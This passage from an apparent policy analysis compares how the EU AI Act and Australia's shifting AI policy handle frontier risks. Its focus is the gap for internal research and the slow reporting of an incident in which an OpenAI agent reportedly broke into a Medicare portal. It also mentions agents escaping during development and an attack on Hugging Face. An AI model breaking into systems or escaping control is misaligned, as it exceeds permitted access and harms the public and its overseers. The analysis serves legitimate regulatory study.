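The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support them to some extent, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. On this reading, a developer that intends to sell a model must manage its risks from then on. The exemption would also be much harder to use if any of the agents ran on a model already on sale. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a developer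 facing a fine of 3% of its sales would have a strong reason to contest this reading before a judge.

The exemption made more sense when the EU wrote the Act. Legislators expected the danger to come from products that people could buy, and they did not want to burden university laboratories. Developers have since begun to give agents long tasks and internet access before release. As is usual with drift, the text has not changed, but it may now leave out some of the most serious risks.

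The duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness, because the Act defines them by results such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent breaks into a server and reads some files, the incident might not qualify.

### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models in September 2024. Companies would have had to test their systems, keep records, make sure people could intervene, and show that they complied. The government asked the public whether to introduce the guardrails by amending existing laws, passing a framework law, or writing a single AI act.

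Ed Husic, the minister behind the plan, lost his cabinet post after Labor won the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had reviewed the gaps in existing law. Husic, by then a backbencher, called for a single AI act instead.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 did not go ahead with the guardrails. It relied on existing law and voluntary guidance, although its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, promised targeted laws "where needed". Ministers could do this without repealing a law or winning a vote, whereas in the EU even a delay needed a bill that members of the Parliament had to back publicly.

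A week earlier, the government had announced an Australian AI Safety Institute within the industry department. Williams (2025), in *'Bravo': Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, reports that experts, who had asked for one for years, were delighted, while the opposition complained of "mixed messages". That complaint did not commit the opposition to stricter or looser rules. Unions also welcomed the institute, and a union statement in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* stressed that it could hold foreign developers to Australian law. But Australian law said little about frontier models, so the institute had few rules of its own to apply, though it could advise other regulators.

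### From an unread email to a promised regulator

Australia's policy began to change before the public heard of any AI agent breaking out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised new AI standards on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called this reversal a significant shift. A new Office of AI in Albanese's department would draft the standards, and a bill would follow in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

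Most of what Albanese promised concerned other problems. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes requirements for large data centers' energy and water use, and protection for workers and creators. Albanese was also still "serious about attracting frontier AI", according to the text of his speech, *AI in Australia's interests*. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) reported a "doomed to failure" criticism from inside Labor.

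OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in arrived two months later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for security reports from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email during a daily check on Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking whether the weakness was real the following Monday and confirmed it the next day. It took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

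OpenAI caused most of the delay, since it had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August. The company later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). But the government had no agreed place to receive such a report. A legal duty to report would not have fixed that, because the government also needs someone who reads the reports and knows whom to call.

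According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked Australian public health service website* (2026), Albanese called the delay "unacceptable" and raised it with Sam Altman in New York. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI. Under the planned law, developers operating in Australia would have to let independent experts evaluate their models, secure them during development and after release, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Those that refused would face large penalties.

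The government published the emails because Fatima Payman, who left Labor in 2024, asked for them in the Senate. The opposition had less to do with it than she did. The emails embarrassed OpenAI and the government about equally, and they gave both main parties a detailed account of what a reporting law would need to cover.

### Legal power against political will

The table applies the five questions about recoverability to both cases, as they stood in early December 2026.

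| Question | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What capacity survived? | The AI Office and a panel of scientists | A new AI Safety Institute |
| What legal power exists? | To demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines, though perhaps not during internal research | None aimed at frontier developers |
| Who is pressing for action? | The Commission, with campaigners and a few members of Parliament | The prime minister, with support from unions |
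| How many veto points must agree? | None to investigate, but the Commission, Parliament and national governments to change the law | The House of Representatives and the Senate |
| How long does action take? | 34 days from OpenAI's admission to the first formal requests, with investigations still pending | 48 days from the public announcement to a promised regulator, with a bill due in 2027 |

Existing powers gave the EU a smaller head start than the status of the two laws would suggest. The August requests would probably have come anyway, and those about the attacks did not come until October. By early December the Commission had asked many questions but had not imposed any penalties.

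The EU had a clearer advantage when a company's answers were poor. The AI Office could reject the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered and require better ones, and the Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading replies. Australian officials mostly had to work with what OpenAI chose to send them. The Commission can also go on to investigate and fine a company without parliamentary approval, whereas Australia still has to write and pass a bill and staff a regulator.

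The AI Act also made a political champion less necessary. No large party group had to campaign for the August requests, because the Act had already made officials responsible for enforcement. When two members of the European Parliament joined campaigners in November to call for full enforcement, they were asking officials to finish work already under way, whereas Husic had to ask for a new law.

But a law cannot supply expertise. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, while Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and almost no legal power. In the letter Uuk summarizes, the campaigners warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

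Australia may end up with the better-designed law because it is writing it later. Its drafters know that agents can escape during development, so they can cover that stage from the beginning, while the EU would have to win a court case or amend the Act to do the same. Australia will benefit only if the bill passes in something like its announced form, and the guardrails the government published in 2024 also looked firm at first.

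Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference is due to the law. The EU has about 450 million people and Australia has fewer than 30 million, so developers have a stronger reason to answer the EU's letters whatever the law requires. The Australian government was also the victim, which probably made Albanese more willing to act, while the Commission was still asking in November where the incidents had affected the EU. The Commission's powers happened to begin within two weeks of OpenAI's admission. If the attack had come in the summer of 2025, the EU would have looked much more like Australia.

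The effect of party politics is even harder to measure here, because the main parties were not fighting over frontier AI in either place. In Australia, they still could. Labor lacks a Senate majority and can pass its bill with either the Greens or the conservative opposition. It passed the carbon price with the Greens, and the next government repealed it. A deal with the opposition might produce a weaker regulator, but the opposition would share responsibility for it.
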